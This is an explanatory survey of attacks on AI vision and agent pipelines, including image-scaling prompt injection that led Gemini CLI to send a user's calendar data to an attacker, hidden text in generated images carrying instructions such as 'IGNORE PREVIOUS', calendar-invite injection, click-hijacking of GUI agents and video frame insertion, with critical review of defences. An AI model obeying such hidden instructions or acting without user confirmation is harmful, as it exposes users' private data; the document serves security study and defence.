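Some AI agents operate a computer using a model that takes a screenshot and an instruction, such as "change the quantity", and writes the coordinates of the next click as text. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) describes a white-box attack on two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround. The attack exploits how software converts this text into a screen position. On a grid from 0 to 1,000, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by 100 units, so the attack concentrates on that digit. In one example, a slightly altered web page made the model click the checkout button instead of the quantity field.

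Ran and Zhao then applied JPEG compression at a quality of 75, or a mild blur, to the altered screenshots. The attacks were untargeted if any wrong click counted and targeted if the click had to land on a chosen element:

| Model and preprocessing | Accuracy without attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
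| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

These figures slightly understate the effect, because compression alone makes OS-Atlas miss about 6% of the elements it would otherwise have found, and the untargeted success rate counts those misses as successful attacks. But Ran and Zhao computed the altered screenshots without accounting for compression or blur. They did not test an attack that does, and they state that their results do not establish robustness against one. Given the history of JPEG defences, the 20% figure is better read as a result for an attacker unaware of the defence than as an estimate of the remaining risk.

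### Three kinds of false security

The first kind of false security arises when a repair works but the attacker moves on to the model. Once the scaler is safe, a test for hidden pictures will correctly show that the problem is gone. The classifier behind it remains as weak as before, and HopSkipJump fooled the bare ResNet-50 in 53% of cases within the set limit. Strengthening the model helps only partly. Gao and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 35.1% under a standard white-box attack. An evaluator has to attack the whole system and count all wrong answers, whatever their cause, to detect this problem.

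A defence can also look strong because the test was too weak, as when the unadapted attack on the median filter succeeded only 34% of the time. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one strong warning sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since an attacker who knows more should not do worse. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating a list of five such signs as a conclusive test, because some defences with unusable gradients do not show them. It is better to adapt the attack to the defence. This can also provide evidence for a defence, as it did for the random filter.

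Finally, the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do, may be too narrow. In the 2020 tests of the median filter, the simulated attacker knew exactly how the filter worked but always wanted to deliver a different picture. Even a much stronger attack with that goal would not have revealed how easily a median can be shifted slightly.

How a study measures the size of a change can narrow its threat model in the same way. Many studies, including *MissClick*, limit the largest change to any single pixel instead of the Euclidean norm. Gao and colleagues note that their gains do not carry over to this measure. To shift an output pixel by two brightness levels, an attacker must change one pixel by two levels with nearest-neighbour scaling, or every pixel in the block by two levels with area scaling. The largest single change is two levels in both cases, so an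 evaluation that uses only this measure cannot distinguish a weak scaler from a safe one.

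## Hidden instructions in images sent to AI assistants

*MissClick* made AI agents click in the wrong place by confusing their models. Many assistants read text in images, so a scaling attack can manipulate them more directly, with a written instruction that appears only when software shrinks the picture. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, Google's AI assistant for the command line, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). After a user gave it a harmless-looking image, the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an attacker.

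### What had to go wrong

The demonstration used Zapier, a service that lets one program act in thousands of others, such as calendars and email. Gemini CLI connects to Zapier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI programs access to outside tools. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server.

The attack, which Trail of Bits published in August 2025, ran as follows:

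1. The user uploaded the image to Gemini CLI.
2. Software shrank the image before passing it to the model, and the hidden text appeared.
3. The model followed the text as if the user had written it, and called Zapier's tools.
4. Zapier's tools sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, without asking the user.

The attack worked because four conditions held at once. The first was that the system automatically shrank large images, which is still common even though newer models are less likely to require a fixed input size.

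The user also had no preview of the shrunken image. Opening the file in an image viewer would have shown only the full-size version.

The model then had to follow text it found in an image, which a scaling attack on a classifier does not require. Trail of Bits does not say how often Gemini followed the hidden text or how many wordings the researchers tried, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not that it works reliably.

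Finally, the tool calls went through without confirmation. Gemini CLI has a "trust" setting for each MCP server that, when on, skips every confirmation for that server's tools. The researchers used what they describe as the default configuration for Zapier's server, which had this setting on.

Downscaling and the lack of a preview hid the text from the user. The text could do damage because the model followed it and the resulting actions were approved automatically. Fixing only the scaler would not have changed either of these, so an attacker could still put the same words in small print at the edge of a large picture and hope that the user overlooked them.

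### Other affected products

Trail of Bits reports successful scaling attacks on five other products or interfaces:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface (API), through a command-line program called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio was especially misleading because it displayed the full-size image while the model processed the shrunken one, so a user who checked the screen would not have seen the model's input.

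The post describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. The researchers say the weakness extends far beyond the products they list, all but one of which are Google's. The post is good evidence that several Google products shared the weakness, but much weaker evidence about assistants in general.

### Identifying the scaler from outside

Trail of Bits had to fit each attack image to the product's scaling method. To identify that method, the researchers used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, moiré patterns and slanted edges. Xiao and colleagues had used hidden animals for the same purpose.

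These patterns work because each scaling method distorts fine detail differently. Closely spaced circles, for example, contain more detail than a small image can hold. A scaler with anti-aliasing blurs them into an even grey, whereas one without it produces false rings. At a slanted edge between black and white, nearest-neighbour scaling leaves a jagged line and bilinear scaling leaves a softer one. Bicubic scaling tends to add a thin halo along the edge, called ringing, because some of its weights are negative. Differences in colour and at the image's borders help distinguish libraries that use the same method.

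Trail of Bits says that the test images were usually enough to identify both the downscaling method and the library's implementation of it. The post does not explain how the researchers read the results from products that never display the shrunken image. They may have asked the assistant what it saw. If that works, an assistant is easier to probe than a classifier that returns only a label.

### Writing in the dark parts of a picture

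Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that makes attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. It is named after anamorphosis, drawing distorted pictures that look right only from a particular viewpoint.

The bicubic version needs a picture with large dark areas. Bicubic scaling gives some of the 16 pixels it combines much more weight than others. Anamorpher brightens the heavily weighted pixels in the background and leaves the places where the letters should appear almost unchanged. The shrunken copy then shows black text on a red background, while the area still looks dark at full size.

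Anamorpher chooses the changes using least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the shrunken image and the one the attacker wants. The same approach works on some versions of bilinear scaling. Trail of Bits illustrates the approach with OpenCV's bicubic method, whose window has a fixed width, but does not say which library or method each affected product used.

The researchers did not report testing whether people notice the changes. In an AI Tinkerers event announcement, one of Anamorpher's two developers promised to zoom in on an attack image to show the audience the altered pixels. The changes are therefore visible to someone who magnifies the image, though few users would have a reason to do so.

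Anamorpher has visual and Python interfaces, and users can add their own scaling algorithm. This makes it useful to developers who want to test their products, as well as to attackers.

Trail of Bits presented the work at Black Hat Europe in December 2025. The abstract of the talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), names other kinds of preprocessing that could carry hidden instructions, including dithering, which uses patterns of dots to imitate missing shades, and changes to audio. It gives no results for either. In the August post, the researchers suggested that phones and other small devices might be at greater risk, because they more often require a fixed image size and their standard software offers weak scalers.

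### Google's response and what changed

Trail of Bits lists the work as a disclosure about Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. Its post doesn't mention a fix or a reply from the companies. SecurityWeek's report on the work, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, also has no comment from Google.

Google did comment on a different Gemini CLI flaw, which it fixed in July 2025. That flaw let an attacker run commands and steal data without any sign in the tool's output. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Google said its security model for the tool centred on sandboxing, which means running programs in a closed-off environment. Tracebit, which found the flaw, pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox would probably not have stopped the calendar theft, because the data left through a Zapier connection the user had set up.

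According to the Gemini CLI documentation, the trust setting that allowed the theft is off by default, and users should turn it on only for servers they "completely control". Users don't completely control Zapier's server, because Zapier runs it. Trail of Bits had described a default configuration that turned the setting on, but in September 2026 Zapier's set-up command for Gemini CLI did not. Zapier's instructions give no reason or date for the difference, so it may be unrelated to the attack.

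Gemini CLI stopped serving individual users and subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans on 18 June 2026, and they can move to a product family called Antigravity (Google, *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*). Customers with paid API keys can still use Gemini CLI (Google, *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, 2026).

The documented safeguards concern what an assistant may do after reading a hidden instruction. It is unclear from these changes whether Google replaced the vulnerable scalers or if Vertex AI Studio now displays the image that the model receives.

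### What the *Chameleon* results measure

Trail of Bits gave no success rates. In December 2025, Zeeshan and Satti gave several for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these are hard to interpret.

*Chameleon* starts by adding random noise to a large image. It sends the image to the model, scores the answer, changes the noise and tries again, up to 50 times. The score is

R = 10s − 0.5d − 0.2(1 − c),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, d measures how much the image has changed, and c is the model's confidence. The researchers compared two ways of searching for a better score. Hill-climbing keeps a change only if it raises the score, while a genetic algorithm combines and mutates a population of 20 candidates.

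According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for static attacks, which do not adjust to the model's answers. Neither figure appears in the results section, which reports 87 successes in 100 trials for hill-climbing and 91 in 100 for the genetic algorithm, but gives no results for a static attack. The advantage over static attacks therefore appears only in the abstract, as does the claim that the attack reduced accuracy in multi-step tasks by more than 45%.

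The sample included only 20 images and one model. Each image must have appeared in several trials, so a few easy images could have raised the success rate considerably.

The definition of success is a bigger problem. The paper defines it as achieving "the injected prompt or adversarial goal", but does not list the hidden prompts or goals. The reported rates of unintended classifications or responses are identical to the success rates, 87% and 91%, so a trial may have counted as a success when the noise merely made the model misidentify the picture. Zeeshan and Satti's explanation for the failures also suggests this. They say that most involved complex images whose distinguishing features survived the shrinking, which would matter for recognising a picture but much less for reading a hidden sentence.

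It is also unclear whether the attack depended on scaling. It succeeded 86% to 92% of the time with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which the researchers took as evidence that it works on many systems. But a scaling attack normally has to be tailored to the exact pixels that the scaler reads, so similar results for all three methods may mean that the noise would have confused the model under any scaler, or with none. The paper has no control test with unscaled images and does not report how often the model gave unintended answers about unmodified images.

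The changes were probably visible in many cases. The paper calls them imperceptible but reports no test with human viewers. Its distance measure is the square root of the average squared pixel change, divided by 255, so it converts directly into brightness levels and into the peak signal-to-noise ratio from earlier sections:

| | Hill-climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 trials | 87 | 91 |
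| Median change (brightness levels) | 18 | 16 |
| Median similarity (decibels) | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Largest change (brightness levels) | 56 | 50 |
| Lowest similarity (decibels) | 13.2 | 14.2 |

At least half of the images were below the 25-decibel threshold for a strong match, and the worst were below the failure threshold of 15. By the paper's own formula, the 56 levels are the typical change across the whole of the worst image, and single pixels may have changed by more, although the paper describes the figure as a pixel-level change that is hard to detect. The scoring did little to prevent such large changes, because a success added 10 points while the largest recorded change subtracted about 0.11.

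Some of the timings are also inconsistent. Hill-climbing averaged 12.47 model calls per trial at 26 seconds per call, which comes to about 324 seconds, but the reported average time to success is 127 seconds.

*Chameleon* shows at most that heavily altered images often made one 2025 model give unintended answers. Its success rates do not measure how likely an assistant is to obey a hidden instruction, and they are not evidence about later models.

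Zeeshan and Satti suggest comparing the model's answers at several image sizes as a defence, but they did not test it. This might detect attack images designed for a single output size. But ordinary small print also becomes unreadable when an image shrinks, so the check could raise false alarms on documents.

### Avoiding downscaling altogether

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. The attack depends on shrinking, so removing that step completely prevents this attack.

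The limit only prevents the attack, though, if no later step shrinks the image. If a service accepts images up to 2000 pixels wide and the model's own software then shrinks them to 1000, the attack still works. It also works through the shrunken overview that some models receive alongside crops of the image.

A strict size limit would also reject most phone photographs unless someone shrank them first. If an app did this automatically before uploading, the vulnerable step would only move from the server to the phone. Avoiding downscaling also costs money, since companies shrink images partly to save computation.

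Operators could instead keep downscaling and choose a safer algorithm. Trail of Bits calls the search for the least vulnerable one "not a robust approach", particularly because scaling attacks are not limited to the three methods that Anamorpher supports. This argument is too broad, because the post does not cover area scaling, which ignores no pixels that an attacker could exploit.

A safe scaler does not fully protect an assistant. A developer who sends images to another company's model may have no control over how that company shrinks them. Area scaling also does not stop a model from reading faint text that a person overlooks, and an image can carry a message that appears even under correct resizing (see the next section). Replacing a weak scaler is still worthwhile because it removes the attacker's easiest way of hiding text.

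### Showing the user what the model sees

If a system transforms an image, Trail of Bits advises always showing the user the result, including in command-line tools and APIs. In the Gemini CLI attack, a preview would have shown the user the readable instruction before the model acted on it.

The preview has to be the same picture that the model receives. If a web page shrinks the image with the browser's scaler instead, the hidden text may not appear in the preview. The preview also has to handle transparency the same way as the model's software, or the alpha-channel attacks described earlier could show the user and the model different pictures. If the model receives several crops and an overview, the user may need to see all of them.

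Even an exact preview helps only if someone looks at it, and usually nobody does when a program sends thousands of images through an API. Gemini CLI can also receive images from outside tools. According to its documentation, the image then goes to the model, while the user sees a summary that text and an image were received. An attacker who can plant an image in a tool's output may not need a scaling attack, since the user could miss even ordinary visible text.

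### Asking before the assistant acts

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, particularly a rule that text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. This rule is a form of containment, so it protects the user even if the scaler is weak, nobody checks the preview and the model follows the hidden instructions.

Hidden instructions can also reach an assistant without an image. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack found by Miggo Security. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. Many companies' calendar settings let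 the attacker read the new event. The attack no longer works, but better image scaling would not have prevented it because the instructions were in text.

The same case shows how hard it is to decide which actions are sensitive. Sending an email to a stranger is an obvious candidate, but creating a calendar event looks routine. A confirmation prompt would have protected the user only if it had displayed the event's contents. Ideally, it would also have shown who could read them.

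People may also approve requests out of habit. When Gemini CLI asks for confirmation, one option is to always allow every tool from that server, which has much the same effect as the setting Trail of Bits exploited. Confirmations can also fail for technical reasons. In separate work, Trail of Bits bypassed human approval in three agent platforms and ran commands on the machines.

Restricting an assistant's tools avoids the need to judge each request. Gemini CLI lets users block individual tools, and its documentation uses the tool that sends Gmail messages as an example. If the Zapier connection had been able to read the calendar but not to send or share anything, the attacker could not have received the data through it.

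The Black Hat abstract recommends a stricter design called the action-selector pattern. The model only translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results, so text in a calendar invitation cannot trigger a further step. An image attached to the request could still influence which action the model chooses, so the model must make that choice without the image. The pattern also rules out much of what people want from an assistant, such as reading a message and deciding what to do about it.

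Confirmation requests and tool restrictions do not stop an attack that only changes the model's answer. One prompt in the *Chameleon* tests asked the model whether to approve or reject something based on an image. If a hidden instruction changes that answer and a person or another program relies on it, the attack succeeds even though the model has not called any tools.

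## Images whose message appears even under correct resizing

Area scaling stops an attacker from hiding a picture in the few pixels that a weak scaler reads. It does not help against an image that hides a message in large areas that are slightly lighter or darker, because a good scaler is supposed to preserve those areas. Such an image can look different at different sizes even when the software works correctly.

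### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined pairs of pictures so that people see one up close and the other from a few metres away. One example looks like a tiger at reading distance and a cheetah from across the room.

The method uses two filters. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes of a picture and removes the fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The hybrid image H of two pictures I₁ and I₂ is

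H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters and the multiplication applies to the pictures' frequency spectra. In one of the examples, G₁ halves the strength of patterns that repeat 16 times across the image and weakens finer ones further. The high-pass filter for the second picture reaches half strength at 24 repetitions. If the two filters overlap too much, the pictures blend and the result looks ambiguous.

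The coarse picture is always visible, but people overlook it up close because the fine picture gives them another explanation for the light and dark areas. In a hybrid of a bicycle and a motorcycle, for example, the motorcycle looks like shadows. The coarse picture is easiest to overlook when the edges of the two pictures line up, and symmetrical or repetitive coarse shapes are hard to hide. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, and those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. The participants did not realise that the image contained two pictures.

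The researchers also put text into the fine detail, which made it readable from less than a metre away but not from two metres. Someone who wants a model to find text that a person misses can instead put the text into the coarse shapes.

### Why anti-aliasing keeps the message

Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, much as stepping back from it does. By the Nyquist condition, a copy 64 pixels wide can hold patterns that repeat up to 32 times across the image. It therefore keeps a coarse picture with a cut-off of 16 repetitions but loses most of a fine picture that starts at 24. A copy 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 repetitions, so it keeps much more of the fine picture, which still masks the coarse one.

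Suppose an image of gravel hides a large dark letter. Inside the letter, half of the pixels in each 4×4 block have a brightness of 60 and half have 140. Outside it, the values are 100 and 180. At full size, neighbouring pixels differ by 80 levels, which makes the average difference of 40 between the letter and its surroundings hard to notice. Area scaling averages each block into a single pixel, with a brightness of 100 inside the letter and 140 outside it, so the gravel texture disappears and the letter becomes visible.

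An ordinary scaling attack changes too few pixels to shift a block's average much, so averaging removes the hidden image. But a letter hidden in a picture of gravel is part of the average, and a scaler that removed it would also remove real shadows and outlines from ordinary photographs.

The scaler therefore has no flaw to fix. Even a perfect model would recognize the letter in the shrunken copy, as a person would, so the attack does depend on preprocessing. But it works because the model receives a smaller image than the person sees.

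### Generating two pictures at once

The original method needs two suitable photographs, but image generators can now produce both pictures together. *Resolution Attack* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to form a picture. At most steps, the model estimates the noise once for a prompt such as "lion" and once for "dog", and the method combines the fine part of the lion estimate with the coarse part of the dog estimate. The first 20 of 300 steps use only the dog prompt, because diffusion models form the broad layout first, and the last 20 use only the lion prompt.

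The researchers made 1,000 such images at 512×512 pixels and shrank them to 64×64. They counted an image as a success if a classifier gave the fine picture's label at full size and the coarse picture's label after shrinking. The success rate ranged from 43.6% for Inception V3 to 71.4% for ResNet-50. It was 63.6% for LLaVA 1.5, an early vision-language model. Yu and colleagues write that the images also deceive people, but they report no test with human viewers.

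### Hiding an instruction in the scene

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid short instructions instead of objects. They drew each instruction as black letters on white and gave this template to ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow a given layout. The prompt always described a scene with a dense texture, such as coffee beans in a wicker basket, a coral reef or rusty metal.

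To improve the generator, they used another model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select images:

1. Generate 5,000 images.
2. Have Qwen2.5-VL look for text in each image at 512×512 pixels, and again after Lanczos scaling has shrunk it to 64×64.
3. Keep only the images whose hidden text it missed at 512 and found at 64.
4. Retrain the first layers of ControlNet on these images, with a little random noise added, and start again.

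The share of images that passed rose from 29.5% to 65.4% after two rounds. A fourth round made the attack less effective on every model tested, so the researchers used the third. The noise keeps the generator from producing smooth areas, where letters stand out. In a separate comparison after 1,000 training steps, the full method succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 45.0% without the noise and 40.0% when all the ControlNet layers were retrained.

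The final test combined 30 instructions, including "IGNORE PREVIOUS" and "CLICK DELETE", with 10 scenes to make 300 images. The images were finalized before being shown to four closed models. Each model had to describe the image and report any visible text, once at 512×512 and once at 64×64. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the answers with the hidden text without access to the image. An attack counted as successful only if the hidden text was missing from the 512×512 answer and present in the 64×64 answer.

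The table compares these images with those from QR Monster, the freely available version of ControlNet that the researchers started from:

| Model | QR Monster, 64×64 | Retrained, 64×64 | Retrained, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.7% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 54.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 41.08% | 58.75% | 17.68% |

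An attacker could therefore achieve most of the attack's effectiveness with a free tool. The benefit of retraining is also hard to isolate, because the researchers ran QR Monster with a stronger control setting (2.1 instead of 1.5). This probably made the letters more visible at full size, and the attack counts as failed if a model reads the text at that size.

### How small the image has to become

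The average success rate fell further, to 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test and conclude that the attack works mainly under aggressive compression. LLaVA 1.5 already accepted 336×336 images, so a single picture that fills a model's input would normally stay well above 64 pixels.

A picture that fills only part of the input can become much smaller when software resizes the whole input. For example, if a web page 1920 pixels wide contains a picture 512 pixels wide, and software shrinks a screenshot of the page to a width of 336 pixels, the picture ends up about 90 pixels wide.

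The test also could not separate the effect of the final size from that of the scaling ratio, because every image started at 512 pixels. Shrinking to 64 pixels gives a ratio of 8, but shrinking to 224 gives only 2.3, which leaves much of the masking texture in place. An attacker could get a ratio of 8 at 224 pixels by starting from an image 1792 pixels wide, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this. When Yu and colleagues started from 768 pixels instead of 512, the success rate rose for all five ImageNet classifiers, so the limit may be less strict than the sweep suggests.

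### Whether people can see the text

Success is judged by the model's output. Zhao and colleagues state that they do not claim the text is invisible to people, and other work suggests that people can often read such text.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 images with such text from a content moderation system. Most were profile pictures, and people had used them to advertise websites or pass on contact details without the moderation model noticing. Here the person is supposed to read the message and the model is supposed to miss it. Six people transcribed all the images, and their transcriptions scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure of how closely they matched the reference text. Four current models did far worse, and shrinking the images helped only some of them:

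| Model | Full size | Shrunk to one eighth | Shrunk to 40×40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |

The six people knew to look for text, so the result does not show how many users would notice it in passing. The senders also wanted people to read these messages, whereas someone attacking an assistant would make the letters fainter. Still, the result shows that a model's failure to read a text is not evidence that a person would miss it.

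In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) hid words and objects in images with the same QR Monster tool. They kept its control setting between 1.2 and 1.4 because people could not perceive the content below 1.2 and the images looked unnatural above 1.4. Zhao and colleagues used 1.5 for their main results, so an attentive person could probably find the text in many of their images, although the settings are not strictly comparable because Zhao and colleagues used a retrained generator.

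The two studies disagree on how well models read such images after shrinking. Li and colleagues report that all 11 of their models recognised more than 90% of the hidden content once the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Peng and colleagues tested newer off-the-shelf models on the same images and found that none exceeded 34%. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues followed up a wrong answer with a question that named the hidden content, and agreeing with such a question is easier than reading the text.

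### What web agents did with the instructions

Zhao and colleagues also placed each image on a web page with ordinary buttons and ten attacker-controlled elements. They had two AI agents complete a task on the page and recorded how often an agent mentioned the hidden instruction and how often it did something the attacker wanted. They do not say in the paper which images they used as the baseline.

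| | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Acted on it | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

If each agent saw all 300 images, as the percentages suggest, the number of harmful actions rose under the attack from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers see evidence of some influence but not of reliable hijacking.

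Even the 4% figure may overestimate the rate in normal use, because the agents were instructed to identify hidden text in the image, whereas the user in the Gemini CLI attack did not know there was any. On the other hand, the agents in this test had little power to do harm, and some of the instructions, such as "FORGET CONTEXT", do not name an action.

The high rates for mentioning the text are surprising, since the page displayed the images at 512×512, the size at which models were supposed to miss it. The screenshot may have shrunk before it reached the model, and telling the agents to look for something hidden probably helped too. The success criterion requires a model to miss the text at 512, so a model that finds the hidden instruction at every size has an attack success rate of zero. A model that is better at finding the text could therefore look safer while receiving more of the attacker's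 instructions.

### Filters that leave the text in place

Zhao and colleagues ran the defence test with 100 images on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It belongs to the same family as the model that selected the training images, which may favour the attack. They also used a different judge, so the success rates cannot be compared with those for the closed models.

| Defence | Attack images | Success without defence | Success with defence |
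|---|---|---|---|
| Area scaling | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| Median filter (3×3 pixels) | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area scaling | 100 | 68% | 69% |
| Blur | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking | 100 | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, attack adapted once | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% |

The first five defences made no measurable difference. The paper does not explain why, but it is probably because the text is in the coarse structure, which all five largely preserve. The blur, for example, had a standard deviation of one pixel. For a wave that repeats f times per pixel, a blur of width σ leaves a fraction e^(−2π²σ²f²) of its strength. The finest wave that a 64-pixel copy can represent repeats 32 times across 512 pixels, so f is 1/16 and about 93% of the wave's strength remains.

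A stronger blur would probably help the attacker. When Peng and colleagues blurred the pictures more heavily but gave a model the same amount of image data, the model's reading score rose from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. These results support the explanation that fine detail masks the text, although they come from a different set of images.

This test also used a simpler median filter than the one from 2020. The 2020 filter has a larger window, but that probably would not have changed the outcome, because the letters are much wider than the texture around them.

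### Comparing readings at several sizes

ScaleGuard, the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, is an input filter that checks whether the text a model reads in an image changes with the image's size. The model reads the image at 512 pixels and then in nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64) and three scaling methods (area, bicubic and Lanczos). If text absent at 512 appears consistently in the smaller versions, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

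Zeeshan and Satti had suggested comparing answers at several sizes, which risks false alarms on documents whose small print becomes unreadable. ScaleGuard avoids these by reacting only to text that appears as the image shrinks. However, it may miss ordinary scaling attacks, because they are usually tailored to one size and one resizing method and would show up in few of the nine versions.

The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on 70 of each. It rejected 28 attack images and no clean ones. Successful attacks fell from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for the second percentage runs from 14.3% to 34.3%. Zero false alarms among 70 clean images is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4%, at which a service that handles thousands of pictures would wrongly reject many of them.

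The results depend heavily on what counts as reading the text. The main judge accepted partial matches. With a judge that required an exact match, the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time without a defence and 5.7% with ScaleGuard.

To test an adaptive attack, the researchers retrained the generator on eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard, then made new images for 40 further cases. ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 17 to 6. It stopped 65% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with 60% before the retraining, so the generator had not learned to evade the filter. The adapted attack also succeeded less often than the original one when there was no defence. The test is therefore weak evidence that ScaleGuard can withstand a determined attacker, who might do better with more examples and more rounds of retraining.

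ScaleGuard also needs ten readings per image, and the paper does not report how long they take. An operator could use a small model for the readings, but it might miss text that the main model finds.

Training a model to read coarse text at full size would remove the disagreement between its readings at different sizes. Peng and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B and raised its score on the moderation images from 26.5 to 88.6, though its scores on ordinary documents fell slightly. This fixes the problem for moderation, because the model can now read what people see. But an assistant trained this way would also read an attacker's hidden instructions without any shrinking, and ScaleGuard would let the images through because the text would already appear in the first reading.

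## Skipped video frames and invisible text characters

Video software often passes only a few frames to the model and discards the rest, as nearest-neighbour scaling does with pixels. An attacker can therefore insert a picture into the frames the model receives, or put a scene in the discarded frames. With text, the software usually passes on every character, but the stored characters can differ from what a person sees on the screen.

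### One frame per second

In early 2017, Google introduced Cloud Video Intelligence, a service that labels the contents of videos. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) took three of Google's sample videos and inserted a still picture once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. When they inserted a car into a wildlife video, the service's top label was "Audi", with 98% confidence, and none of its labels were related to animals. Pictures of a building, a plate of food and a laptop had the same effect.

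*Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, a follow-up by Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), explains why. The researchers submitted the same video several times and got identical results, so the service was not choosing frames at random. They then made a one-minute video that showed only a building, and replaced one frame in every second with an image of a car. All the labels were about cars when they replaced the first frame of each second, and about buildings when they replaced any later frame. The service was evidently reading only the first frame of each second, and this held for videos of different lengths, frame rates and formats.

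A one-minute video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames, of which the service read 60 (numbers 1, 26, 51 and so on). The table shows what different insertions do to this sample:

| Frames replaced | Share of the video | Share of the sample | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of every second | 4% | 100% | inserted picture only |
| First of every other second | 2% | 50% | inserted picture only |
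| Second of every second | 4% | 0% | original video only |
| Two random frames per second | 8% | about 8% | mostly as for the original, none for the inserted picture |

Surprisingly, the labels described only the inserted image, even though it made up just half of the sampled frames. Perhaps this is because the same image produces the same labels every time, while the labels for ordinary footage change with the scene. At lower insertion rates, some videos received labels for both the image and the original footage.

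Even a perfect model would have answered "car" given 60 pictures of a car. The researchers also tried attacking the model itself with videos made of adversarial examples, but only the attack on the sampling fooled the service.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that viewers would not take in the inserted picture, because people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend an image and each frame lasts only 40. They do not report testing this on viewers, who might well notice a flicker every second without recognising the car. The attack still worked when the inserted frame was a blend of three quarters original frame and one quarter car picture, which would make the flicker much fainter.

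The attack also showed up in the service's list of scene changes. The service apparently detected these by comparing neighbouring frames, and it divided the one-minute video into 60 scenes, one for each inserted car. Brightening a single frame by 10 levels also produced a false scene change, so a faintly blended image would probably have done the same. An operator could have flagged videos whose scenes changed exactly once per second.

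### Choosing frames at random

The researchers propose reading the same number of frames but choosing them at random. If the attacker replaces K of the r frames in each second, on average K/r of the sample comes from the attacker. For one frame in 25, this is 4% instead of 100%.

A service that samples frames at random can still read the inserted picture. If it reads one random frame per second for a minute, the chance that it reads at least one inserted frame is 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or about 91%. But most of the sampled frames would still come from the original video. For inserted frames to make up a third of the sample, the attacker would have to replace a third of the video, which anyone watching would notice.

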